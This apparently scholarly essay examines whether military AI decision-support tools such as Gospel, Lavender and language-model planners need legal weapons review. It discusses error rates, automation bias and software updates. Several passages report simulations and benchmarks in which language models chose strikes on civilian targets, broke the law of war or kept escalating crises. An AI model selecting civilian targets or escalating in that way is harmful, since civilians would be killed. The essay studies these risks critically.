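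Neither test settles whether a general language model needs review, because both concern a piece of equipment, and such a model has no fixed role. The same model may summarise a leave policy and recommend a bomb for a strike. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), say that software not originally made for military purposes should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. But a ministry may buy a language model for office work, and planners may start using it for targeting months later without any purchase or decision that would prompt a review. The word "adoption" in Article 36 arguably covers this change in use, but in practice someone would have to notice it.

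### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known real examples are Israeli. Gospel combines intelligence data to identify buildings and other structures as possible targets. Lavender does the same for people, marking suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks marked people to their homes. According to Buchan's summary of the press reports, human analysts check the suggestions, intelligence officers decide whom or what to target, and others plan the attack.

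Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army authorised its wide use after checking several hundred names by hand and finding the system right about 90% of the time. The errors included people with only a loose link to an armed group, or none. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name early in the war, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

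The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Mimran, a former Israeli government lawyer writing in the journal JUSTICE (2026), reports that military procedure confines such systems to early intelligence gathering. Later stages include corroboration and a check by legal advisers. The military has also said that a target selected by an AI system goes through further steps to ensure meaningful human involvement. Both accounts could be partly true, since these statements describe procedure and the officers were describing practice.

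The factual dispute affects whether Lavender needs review. If Lavender only brings existing records together, it is closer to McClelland's display software, which needs no review. If it rates people by how closely they resemble known militants, as Abraham reported, it produces a target profile and is a means of warfare. The SIPRI formula would cover it either way, because cross-referencing intelligence to update information on suspected fighters is still processing information for targeting. Buchan concludes that all three tools are means of warfare, even though a human makes the final decision. Mimran reaches the same conclusion about Gospel and Fire Factory, another Israeli decision-support system.

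Article 36 does not bind Israel, so the analysis describes what a party to the Protocol would have to do with the same tools. It is unclear whether Israel reviewed them anyway. Mimran writes that Israel, unlike the United States, has no review procedure, which contradicts Buchan's account. No review of Gospel or Lavender appears to be public.

### Routes into Article 36

Buchan argues that Lavender is itself a means of warfare because it helps people find enemy forces and so has a direct impact on Israel's offensive capability. The argument is simple and uses a definition that already has some support among states, but the word "direct" in that definition is vague.

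Klonowska would ask four questions about any item, weapon or not. Does it, or its expected use, risk breaking international law? Is it integral to military decisions such as targeting? Does it interpret or filter information into something people can act on? Is it meant for use in the conduct of hostilities? *Article 36* (2022), a longer chapter by Klonowska, words the criteria slightly differently and requires review only if an item meets all four. The first criterion is awkward as a threshold, because a government may not know whether a tool risks breaking the law until it has done much of the review. The other three are more useful. The logistics forecaster fails the fourth, and the plain video feed fails the third.

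Buchan reads the chapter as implying that decision aids may be means of warfare, but as ultimately relying on the view that they are at least methods of warfare. If they are reviewed as methods, the reviewer has to look at how people use the software. Suppose a headquarters decides that analysts will approve as a target anyone whose score exceeds a threshold, after a short check. The software might be lawful under a slower procedure, so the software and the procedure need to be reviewed together. A reviewer who treated the software as a means of warfare could miss this by considering only the program. Reviewing it as a method has its own weakness, since governments rarely review methods at all.

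Under the Pentagon's narrower policy, a decision-support tool needs a review only if it is part of a weapon. Maven, which serves many units and many kinds of weapon, seems not to need one. American lawyers may still examine such a platform under other procedures.

In a 2024 Articles of War article, Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, proposes another way to decide which software needs review. The article concerns autonomous weapons, for which the traditional review is too limited because it covers whether a weapon is capable of lawful use and leaves targeting rules to the commander. Copeland adds a "functional review" of the software, covering only the functions regulated by the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The reviewer identifies the rule that governs each function and the standard for complying with it, then gathers performance data and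 tests the function in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer also determines how much human control the function needs and who is responsible, and may conclude that the system can perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another.

Using this test to decide which decision aids need review extends Copeland's idea, because the process still begins by asking whether the item is a weapon, means or method under the state's own definition. But the test sorts the five cases better than the definitions do. No rule on attacks governs finding a route or forecasting a brigade's own fuel use. Labelling a warehouse is part of distinction and the duty to verify. Article 57 applies to ranking, even though ranking looks like pure military preference, because it requires an attacker choosing among targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the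 one likely to endanger civilians least. The language model doesn't need a single classification, since the rules apply when it recommends a bomb but not when it drafts a leave policy.

The same approach can separate functions that press accounts conflate. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of the reported Israeli tools into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Under this division, Lavender would mainly classify people and Where's Daddy? would mainly locate them. A reviewer would ask different questions about each tool. For example, a tool that finds people at home raises a question about the families living there, even if everyone on its list is a fighter.

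### Whether the human decision breaks the link

The main objection to requiring review is that decision-support software has no direct impact. A person receives the output, has a legal duty to verify the target, and makes the decision. Intelligence officers also make recommendations, sometimes wrong ones, and nobody submits those recommendations to a weapons review. On this view, if influencing a decision were enough to require review, every briefing slide would need one too.

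The objection is too strong because it would also exclude equipment that almost everyone accepts as a means of warfare. For example, many human decisions come between the use of a mine-clearance vehicle and the death of an enemy soldier. The test in the definition is the effect on a force's capacity to attack, and a tool that produces targets faster than analysts could find them plainly increases that capacity.

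Klonowska answers that recognition software selects and labels the frames an analyst sees, whereas an analyst watching a video feed decides what matters. People tend to accept the software's results and may gradually lose the skill to work without it. Klonowska gives the example of facial recognition that misidentifies certain women more often than other people. An officer approving its matches one at a time could not easily see the pattern. A building that the software never flags may also get no human attention, even if it is the more important target.

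How much weight the human check deserves depends on how thorough it is. If an analyst goes back to the original intercepts and images and builds the case again, the software has only suggested where to look. That is roughly what the Israeli military says happens. If the analyst spends 20 seconds confirming that the name is a man's, the software has in effect made the decision. A reviewer can't know which to expect without asking how the forces will use the tool, and that question is part of the review. The human check is therefore a good reason to approve a system on condition that the check is done, but a poor reason to skip the review.

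Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* raises a different doubt, arguing that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review because the failures in Gaza lay less in the systems' design than in how the forces used them. This is a fair warning against expecting too much of review. A requirement for ten minutes of checking would have achieved nothing if commanders allowed 20 seconds, and only discipline and later investigation could have dealt with that. But it is also uncertain whether anyone would be held responsible afterwards. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the growing use of these systems is opening a gap in criminal accountability, which courts should close by adapting command responsibility and accessory liability. The objection relies on a human who answers for the strike, so it is weaker if courts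 struggle to hold that person to account.

### Calls for new rules

Some critics think review under existing law is not enough. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed new rules. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Moyes and Guyot, says these rules should prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and let people refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems. The group argues that the law of war depends on moments of human moral judgment, which mass target generation erodes. A legal review under Article 36 could not address that concern, because it only determines whether current law prohibits a tool.

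The disclosure rule seems the most practical of these, and would help resolve disputes like the one over Lavender. The right to refuse is harder to imagine in wartime, since a force is unlikely to delete data on people it suspects of fighting against it. Moyes and Guyot do not say how such a right would work. States might add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or do neither, and Blanchard and Bruun think each option is defensible.

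An authoritative restatement of the existing law is also some way off. The Lieber Institute at West Point is preparing an expert manual on AI in warfare, and work on it will continue into 2027. The project has expanded from autonomous weapons to include decision-support tools, according to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), the report of a drafting meeting in Singapore. The manual will record a range of reasonable legal views, so it may well describe the disagreement over scope without resolving it.

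### The cost of reviewing everything

A wide reading of "means" could overwhelm reviewers. Sweden's delegation handles only two or three reviews a year, and Belgium's committee has six permanent members, who usually must agree unanimously. A modern headquarters may run dozens of programs that use targeting data, and each may change often enough that reviewers must decide when a modified tool counts as new. If they had to examine every program in the same depth, one that ranks targets might get as brief a review as one that displays a map.

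Most established procedures already screen out items that don't need review. In Belgium, the head of the defence ministry's legal department can decide that an item falls outside the definitions before the committee sees it. Norway exempts purchases that obviously fall outside Article 36. Similar screening for software would need a clear test, and it is easier to determine whether a program performs a function that the rules on attacks regulate than how direct its impact is.

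Lighter reviews could also save time. Vestner and Borgesano note that Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, and suggest this as a model for AI. It would suit a program that staff adapt for one operation, but would suit a platform used in every strike much less well, because an adviser in the field can test so little. Delay has risks too. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that forces are adopting AI faster than they test it, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground.

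The number of attacks a tool affects is a better guide to review priority than whether it looks like a weapon. Software that chooses hundreds of targets a day is therefore a higher priority than a new rifle round. For a general language model, the easiest sensible course is probably to bar planning staff from using it to nominate targets, choose munitions or estimate civilian harm, and to review each of those uses only when someone asks to permit it.

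## What a reviewer needs to know about accuracy and use

Reviewers need to know how often target-nominating software is wrong, just as they need to know how accurately a rocket lands. The software will label some civilians as fighters and some homes as ammunition stores, and whether a force can lawfully rely on it depends on how often this happens. Wolf argues that using the software may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the errors are extremely common and operators do not correct them. If the errors are less common, the force still has to reduce them as far as is feasible.

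Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, reach a similar view from the commander's position. They argue that a commander who attacks on a tool's recommendation without adequate grounds for trusting it does no better than flipping a coin and breaches the duty to verify the target. They do not count a tool that merely informs a commander's decision as a means or method of attack, which is a narrower view than Buchan's. But the duty to verify applies either way, so somebody needs the error figures even if Article 36 does not require a review.

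### Three measures of error

Suppose a tool flags people it classes as fighters rather than civilians. Its sensitivity is the share of actual fighters that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of actual civilians that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. Suppliers can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate in a laboratory, on people whose status they already know, but an officer looking at a flag needs to know the precision.

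In an invented example, a town has 10,000 residents, 200 (2%) of whom are fighters. The tool, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, flags 180 of the fighters and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 civilians. Of the 670 people on the officer's list, 180 are fighters, so the precision is about 27%.

This tool classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 residents correctly, so the supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

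Now suppose the force uses the same tool near the front, in an area that most civilians have fled, so that 30% of the 10,000 people there are fighters. The tool flags 2,700 fighters and 350 civilians, and its precision rises to about 89%, although nobody has changed the software. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × share of fighters) ÷ (sensitivity × share of fighters + false positive rate × share of civilians)

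With these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only where fighters make up more than about 5% of the population.

The phrase "rate of false positives" can hide the difference between these measures. Wolf defines it as the rate at which people outside the target class are classified as targets, which is the false positive rate as defined here. But one of Wolf's examples describes precision instead: two of every ten people the tool classifies as targets are civilians. In the invented town, the first figure would be 5% and the second 73%. A reviewer who receives a single error figure should therefore ask what it is a percentage of. The 90% reported for Lavender, for example, seems to be a precision, so it would not show how many militants the tool missed or how it would perform in a population with fewer of them.

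### What the approval has to specify

To be useful, an approval has to specify where and for what purpose staff may use the tool, since one that simply declared it lawful would cover both the town and the front. In the town, staff might use the flags to decide where to send a drone for a closer look, since a mistake would mostly waste surveillance time. They could not treat a flag as sufficient grounds for an attack, because nearly three in four flagged people would be civilians and the law requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. Near the front, a flag is much better evidence, but the list still contains 350 civilians, so a careful reviewer would probably require confirmation from a separate source there too.

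The share of people in an area who are fighters is an estimate, often a poor one, and it changes as people flee and return. The reviewer could ask for the system's precision at several plausible shares and base the conditions of use on the lowest result.

The approval should also specify the threshold. Many such tools give each person a score, and someone decides how high it must be for the person to count as a target. Wolf describes a tool that is right 99% of the time about people who show every feature it looks for, but only half of the real targets show them all. If the force accepts people who show 90% of the features, it finds more enemies but also flags more civilians. In the table, the stricter threshold is assumed to cut sensitivity to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.5%.

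| Use of the tool | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, 2% fighters | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Front, 30% fighters | 2,700 | 300 | 350 | 89% |
| Town, stricter threshold | 120 | 80 | 49 | 71% |

Changing a threshold may take an operator a few seconds. A commander who wants more targets could move the tool from the third row back to the first without anyone changing the model.

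No treaty sets a required level of precision. Sari and Evans point out that lawyers have not agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The requirement also varies with the situation. A headquarters that chooses when and where to attack can reasonably verify more than a patrol that has just walked into an ambush. Wolf judges whether a precaution is "feasible" by weighing the civilians it would spare against its military burden, such as delay or extra computing. A force therefore has a strong reason to spend time halving the errors of a tool that is wrong about two targets in ten, and a weaker one if the tool is wrong about one in a hundred. The force cannot make this comparison until it has measured the errors, so Wolf treats measuring them as the first precaution.

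### Why test results may not carry over

The formula assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same when the tool moves to a new place, but they often change.

Software often cannot detect what makes someone a lawful target. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is only evidence of that, though usually very good evidence. The evidence is weaker for armed groups that do not wear uniforms. Wolf cites press reports that the features used in Gaza included frequent changes of phone and address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Each of these may be weak evidence alone and stronger in combination. But bombardment also makes civilians change address, so a pattern learned before a war could flag many more civilians once the war starts.

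The training data can create a similar problem. Wolf imagines a tool trained on data from a place where most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The tool may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of a fighter. If the force then uses it where the civilians also belong to that group, the false positive rate will rise, perhaps steeply, and the original test would not have shown this.

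Terrain and population matter as well. Perry World House's article, by an engineer and a lawyer, argues that almost no dataset could capture every aspect of a battlefield and that simulations cannot fully reproduce one. It also questions whether engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into such systems. A reviewer can still ask which conditions the testers left out. If every image in the test came from open desert, the approval should not extend to cities.

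An enemy will also try to make the tool fail. Fighters who learn that changing phones attracts attention can keep the same phone, or hand their old ones to civilians. Sari and Evans note that attackers can exploit how a machine-learning model recognises patterns, in addition to using the jamming and false signals that affect ordinary sensors. An ordinary accuracy test does not measure how the tool performs against such an enemy, because test subjects who do not know about the tool have no reason to deceive it.

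These failures are harder to notice because the software may give no usable reason for its output. If an analyst can see that a tool flagged a man because of his phone records, the analyst can check whether the phone is his, but a bare score of 87 leaves nothing to check. Sari and Evans discuss a fictional case from a British government ethics toolkit, in which a commander orders an urgent strike based on the output of software that used flawed data about civilian movements. If the commander had no sound basis for relying on the software, the staff would have had to review its output themselves, perhaps by collecting and reassessing all the intelligence by hand. That would slow the targeting cycle to human speed, and Sari and Evans ask what purpose the tool would then serve.

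This objection seems too pessimistic for some uses. A tool that finds one suspicious lorry in a week of video saves a lot of work even if an analyst then studies the lorry from scratch. The objection is stronger when the tool combines hundreds of weak signals about a person, because there may be no single piece of evidence for the analyst to examine.

### Verification before the operator sees a target

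Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins long before the last person looks at a target, the stage that most discussion concerns. Before an operator sees a name, someone has decided which group of people is a lawful target, whether to use software to find its members, what features the software should use and what score is high enough. After the operator approves the name, someone has to find the person, perhaps using another tool that has its own errors. A mistake at any of these stages can kill a civilian, and a later check may not catch it.

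Legal commentators mostly illustrate the Article 57 duty with cases where the attacker knows what an object is, such as a bridge, and must decide whether it is a military objective. Wolf points out that some also include cases of mistaken identity, such as NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers believed was a different building. A committee that examined that air campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal likewise said that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

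Wolf argues mainly from the purpose of the rule. Suppose a staff carefully establishes that a factory makes weapons, and the aircraft then bomb from so high that the crews cannot tell it from the civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only identifying the target, careless bombing could lawfully undo that work. By the same reasoning, careful approval by an operator cannot make up for a tool whose designers chose features that many civilians share.

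An engineer who chose the features two years before the war was not planning or deciding upon an attack, and appealing to a rule's purpose does not easily change that. It makes more sense to place the duty on the commanders and staff who choose to use the tool, and to require them to find out how others built and tested it. Sari and Evans reach this result by a different route. They argue that commanders do not have to test software personally and may rely on the work of those who developed, assured and reviewed it, if that work gives them real grounds for confidence. For this to work, the reviewer's findings have to reach the commander in a usable form, including the error rates and the conditions under which testers measured them.

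### Automation bias and the operator's check

A human check can greatly improve the precision of a weak tool's flags. Suppose analysts in the invented town study all 670 flags and reject 80% of the wrongly flagged civilians and, by mistake, 10% of the fighters. That leaves 162 fighters and 98 civilians, so precision rises from 27% to about 62%. If the analysts are rushed and reject only 20% of the civilians and none of the fighters, precision rises only to about 31%.

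It helps if the analysts use information that the software did not have. Wolf gives the example of analysts reportedly checking whether a person marked by Lavender was male. This check catches only one kind of mistake and would not identify a male civilian who was marked because his phone records resemble a fighter's.

Automation bias makes the check weaker than it appears. An operator may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission), for instance by missing a school that the software did not mark. People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Accidents have involved both relying too much on automation and disregarding correct information from it. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, after the automated identification system made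 errors and crews relied on the automatic settings, as was their practice. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, by one account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds to look and with some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer, while the remaining rounds offered no advice, as a control. The researchers varied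 at random whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the middle group knew enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits. People were also more likely to switch in harder rounds, and less likely if they had done well in practice. These figures measure reliance, which is not bias when the advice turns out to be right. A reviewer can conclude that operators' training affects how they use a tool, but cannot get an error rate for trained analysts from these results.

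In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied people closer to the military users of these systems. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

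The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals roughly equal the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If they counted all those rounds, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

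The lower rate among cadets is some evidence that military training helps, but the survey conditions were very different from those in a targeting cell. The cadets were volunteers on an introductory course who looked at ten aircraft in a survey that took about twelve minutes. They were not tired or under pressure from a superior to find more targets. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. The public was surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later, so the time gap may explain some of the difference.

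Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. What the forces tell operators about a tool's testing therefore affects how carefully they check its output. If staff learn that a tool is "95% accurate", as the supplier of the invented tool could claim, they may check its flags less carefully in the town where three in four are wrong.

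A test of the software alone cannot tell a reviewer how many civilians will remain on a target list after the human check. *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article by Shoker and Dorsey, argues that testers should examine the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. Testers could, for example, add known civilians to a list of nominated targets and have trained analysts work through it at the speed the headquarters expects in war. If the analysts catch most of the civilians with ten minutes per name but few with 20 seconds, the approval should require ten minutes. The test would also need to last as long as a real shift, since analysts may catch fewer civilians in the twelfth hour than in the first.

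Measuring the time a system saves does not replace testing its accuracy. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified this claim and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

### Language models that choose targets

A language model is harder to measure than a classifier because it can answer almost any question, and nobody can list all the possible answers in advance. Researchers have therefore put models into simulated conflicts and counted the targets the models selected.

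*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulations, 30 per model, split equally between crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six invented nations for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. The list included messages, diplomacy and 15 kinds of strike, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

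Drinkall's civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the equivalent for dual-use targets.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

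Both measures are counts rather than rates, and each simulation allowed up to 252 actions. The difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear, but the differences in dual-use strikes were not. Drinkall also estimated the expected deaths from a strike on each type of civilian and dual-use target, based on three past attacks of that type. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected deaths for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

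The civilian strikes are the most worrying result, because the list plainly labelled those targets as civilian and no military aim required hitting them. The dual-use figures are less informative, because a strike on a bridge, for example, can be lawful depending on how the enemy uses it and how many people are on it, and the simulation included neither fact. Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may also have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. There was no human comparison group. The study shows that models given identical instructions can behave quite differently, so a reviewer cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to another.

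Newer models have superseded all three, and newer tests give a more mixed picture. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Experts in military law annotated each scenario, and the legal problems included human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models of the kind that could run on field equipment broke it in close to 70% of cases. Models did worse in complex terrain, when information was missing, and when engineers had compressed them to run on weaker hardware. Making them reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

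The result on compression is probably the most useful for a reviewer. A force might test a large model in a data centre and then install a compressed copy in a vehicle under the same product name. The approval should cover only the tested version.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US rules on the law of war, the use of force and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. One question describes a strike expected to kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it, and the right answer simply states the proportionality rule. Another asks how an ethics official should handle an enquiry about a senior officer's financial disclosure. A high score shows that a model can recognise a rule, but not that it can apply it to a doubtful target. GPT-4o was among the top scorers at 95.4%, yet it chose to attack at least one civilian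 target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

The rise in expected deaths over the course of Drinkall's simulations suggests that short tests may miss some problems. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises, similarly found that the models more often kept escalating than recognised when to stop. The study did not test the choice of targets, but its findings are a reason to test a planning assistant in a long exercise as well as with single questions.

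### What suppliers hold and why reviewers may not see it

A reviewer has to get much of the evidence from the supplier and the armed forces. The supplier knows where the training data came from, who labelled it, which cases the model gets wrong and how its errors change with the threshold. The armed forces have facts the supplier lacks, such as whether the people and buildings they attacked were what the software indicated. Calculating the tool's precision in the field requires information from both.

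Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data and methods secret, and a reviewer may have no right to see them unless the contract requires disclosure. Sari and Evans add that the law of armed conflict does not oblige industry to make its products comply, so a ministry that asks too late may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law.

Sometimes the evidence a reviewer needs does not exist. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the companies that make the leading language models largely set their own safety tests, which do not cover international law or military decision support. Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, so this is partly an insider's account. The companies' published scores come mostly from controlled tests that compare products, and they show little about how an analyst would use the model under pressure.

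Governments could run the missing tests themselves, but some are losing the staff who could do it. Shoker and Dorsey cite Pentagon figures showing that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

Most proposals try to settle the matter before a state buys the system. Perry World House's article recommends that states make suppliers demonstrate compliance as a condition of procurement and require, from the design stage, that auditors can examine how a system reaches its results. Sari and Evans want the British Ministry of Defence to decide what the law requires of AI systems and tell companies early. The ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, so a company that wanted to build a lawful targeting tool would find little in it about what to measure. Shoker and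 Dorsey go further, calling for proof before deployment, independent audits of both the software and how people use it, and enough openness for the public to judge.

The demand for public openness will meet the most resistance, because an enemy could use a detailed list of a tool's weaknesses. That is a good reason to withhold some results from the public, but not from the state's own lawyers. A ministry can also get around part of the secrecy by testing the finished product on its own collection of cases, which the supplier never sees. It would learn the error rates without learning how the model works. A small country may lack both the data to build such a collection and the bargaining power to demand the supplier's, although allies could pool their cases.

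If the supplier refuses and the ministry cannot run its own test, the reviewer has no basis for finding that staff may rely on the tool's output. The reviewer can still approve a narrower use, in which the software only suggests where analysts should look.

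## Reviewing a system that keeps changing

An error rate applies to one version of a tool, at one setting, in one population. The contractor had replaced the model behind the 03:40 warehouse entry eleven days earlier, so even a careful review two years ago measured a different model. Article 36 covers only a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, and the drafters did not define "new" either. An army may not have to reconsider whether a rifle is new until it changes the ammunition, but it may have to reconsider this for targeting software every month.

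### Six kinds of change

Some software keeps learning from what it encounters during use, so two copies that were identical on delivery can behave differently after a month on different fronts. The goal stays the same, but the way the software pursues it changes. A gun that tracks vehicles might learn to aim further ahead of fast ones, which raises no legal problem. A tool that looks for fighters might learn to flag men who visit a particular clinic, which would be a serious problem even though its goal had not changed.

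Scheduled retraining is easier to control. Engineers collect recent examples, train a new version away from the battlefield and install it, perhaps every few weeks. The software stays fixed between installations, so testers can examine each version before anyone relies on it.

The other kinds of change can leave the program the lawyers reviewed exactly as it was. Many tools are applications that send data to a separate model and display its output, and a supplier can replace the model without changing the application or its name. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but more of one kind, such as mistaking ambulances for troop carriers.

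Staff can also change a threshold in a settings menu or edit the prompt, the written instruction that accompanies each request to a language model. A planner who adds "include doubtful cases" to the prompt will get a longer list of possible ammunition stores, and more of them will be civilian buildings such as barns.

Technicians can add or lose a data feed. If a tool starts to receive phone locations from one network, it will hold more data on that network's customers than on anyone else, and it may flag more of them for that reason alone.

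A force can also take the tool to another theatre or give it another purpose. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Moving it from a desert to the mountains in winter changes none of its components, but the test results no longer show how it will perform. Similarly, a tool that staff used to direct drones becomes riskier when they start using its flags to nominate targets.

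Changing a threshold can have a large effect. In the invented town of 200 fighters and 9,800 civilians, suppose the reviewer approved the tool at a setting with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 160 fighters and 196 civilians. If staff then lower the threshold to find more fighters, raising the sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 5%, the tool flags 180 fighters and 490 civilians. The change adds 20 fighters and 294 civilians to the list and lowers the precision from 45% to 27%.

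### Rival tests for a new review

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. A state would have to repeat its review if software that defends its own networks acquired the ability to pursue an intruder into the enemy's networks, but not if engineers made a drone lighter to save fuel. If every alteration required a review, the word "new" would be redundant, because a treaty that covers "new" weapons would in effect cover all weapons all the time.

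The difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Buchan accepts that this depends on the facts of each case, so somebody has to gather and judge those facts. The ICRC guide does not settle the matter, because it counts a weapon as new if a modification "alters its function", but also if someone modifies it after it has passed a review, with no minimum size for the modification. A lower threshold arguably leaves the tool's function unchanged, since it still flags suspected fighters. It would be odd to treat 294 more civilians on a target list as immaterial, but a lawyer who looked only at function could do so.

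The British defence ministry's pamphlet sets a stricter test, under which any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. The person who installs an update therefore doesn't have to judge its legal importance, and a change of purpose counts even if the software is the same. However, monthly updates to dozens of programs would mean hundreds of reviews a year. The rule also covers improvements, so a force might keep a model that makes more mistakes to avoid another review, which would be bad for civilians.

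Australia's guide to weapons reviews, dated April 2024, commits to reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their life, from inception through acquisition to use in service. This approach suits software that can go wrong at any time. It also costs the most, because the lawyers need continuing test results and field data, as well as staff to read them. A continuous review may also have no point at which someone must approve or reject the system.

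Buchan rejects the idea that states must review AI systems continuously, and the text of Article 36 seems to support this view. It requires review during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, and does not mention later use in the field. But commanders need sound reasons each time they rely on a tool, because Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets. A force that stops checking its software after the first approval could therefore comply with Article 36 and still breach the rules on attacks.

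Buchan adds that a change in the state's legal obligations also triggers a new review, even if the software stays the same. If the talks on autonomous weapons produce a treaty, its parties would have to reassess systems they had already approved.

### Lessons from cyber weapons and from learning in the field

Reviewers of cyber weapons met the same problem earlier. Operators adapt a cyber tool to the network it will enter, and may have to adapt it again when the defenders repair a flaw. Vestner and Borgesano's Lieber Institute article draws on this experience for guidance on when a learning AI tool should be reviewed again. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* uses the phrase "significant changes", which Buchan adopts.

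The lesson from cyber tools is to judge a change by its effects rather than by the amount of code changed. A programmer can rewrite most of a cyber tool to hide it from virus scanners without altering what it does to the target, while a few added lines can turn a tool that monitors a power station into one that shuts it down. This approach suits threshold changes in targeting software. The comparison is weaker when it comes to noticing changes. A cyber tool that has changed significantly usually does something visibly different, such as deleting files it used to copy. A targeting tool goes on producing the same kind of list with a different proportion of mistakes, which nobody will notice without measuring.

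On a plain reading, Article 36 requires the reviewer of a weapon that learns in the field to decide before deployment whether everything it might learn would be lawful. The reviewer must foresee the events the weapon could meet, the adjustments it could make in response, and how an enemy might exploit them. All but the most restricted systems have too many combinations to test. Many lawyers have therefore proposed periodic reviews after deployment, to check that the system has not learned unlawful behaviour.

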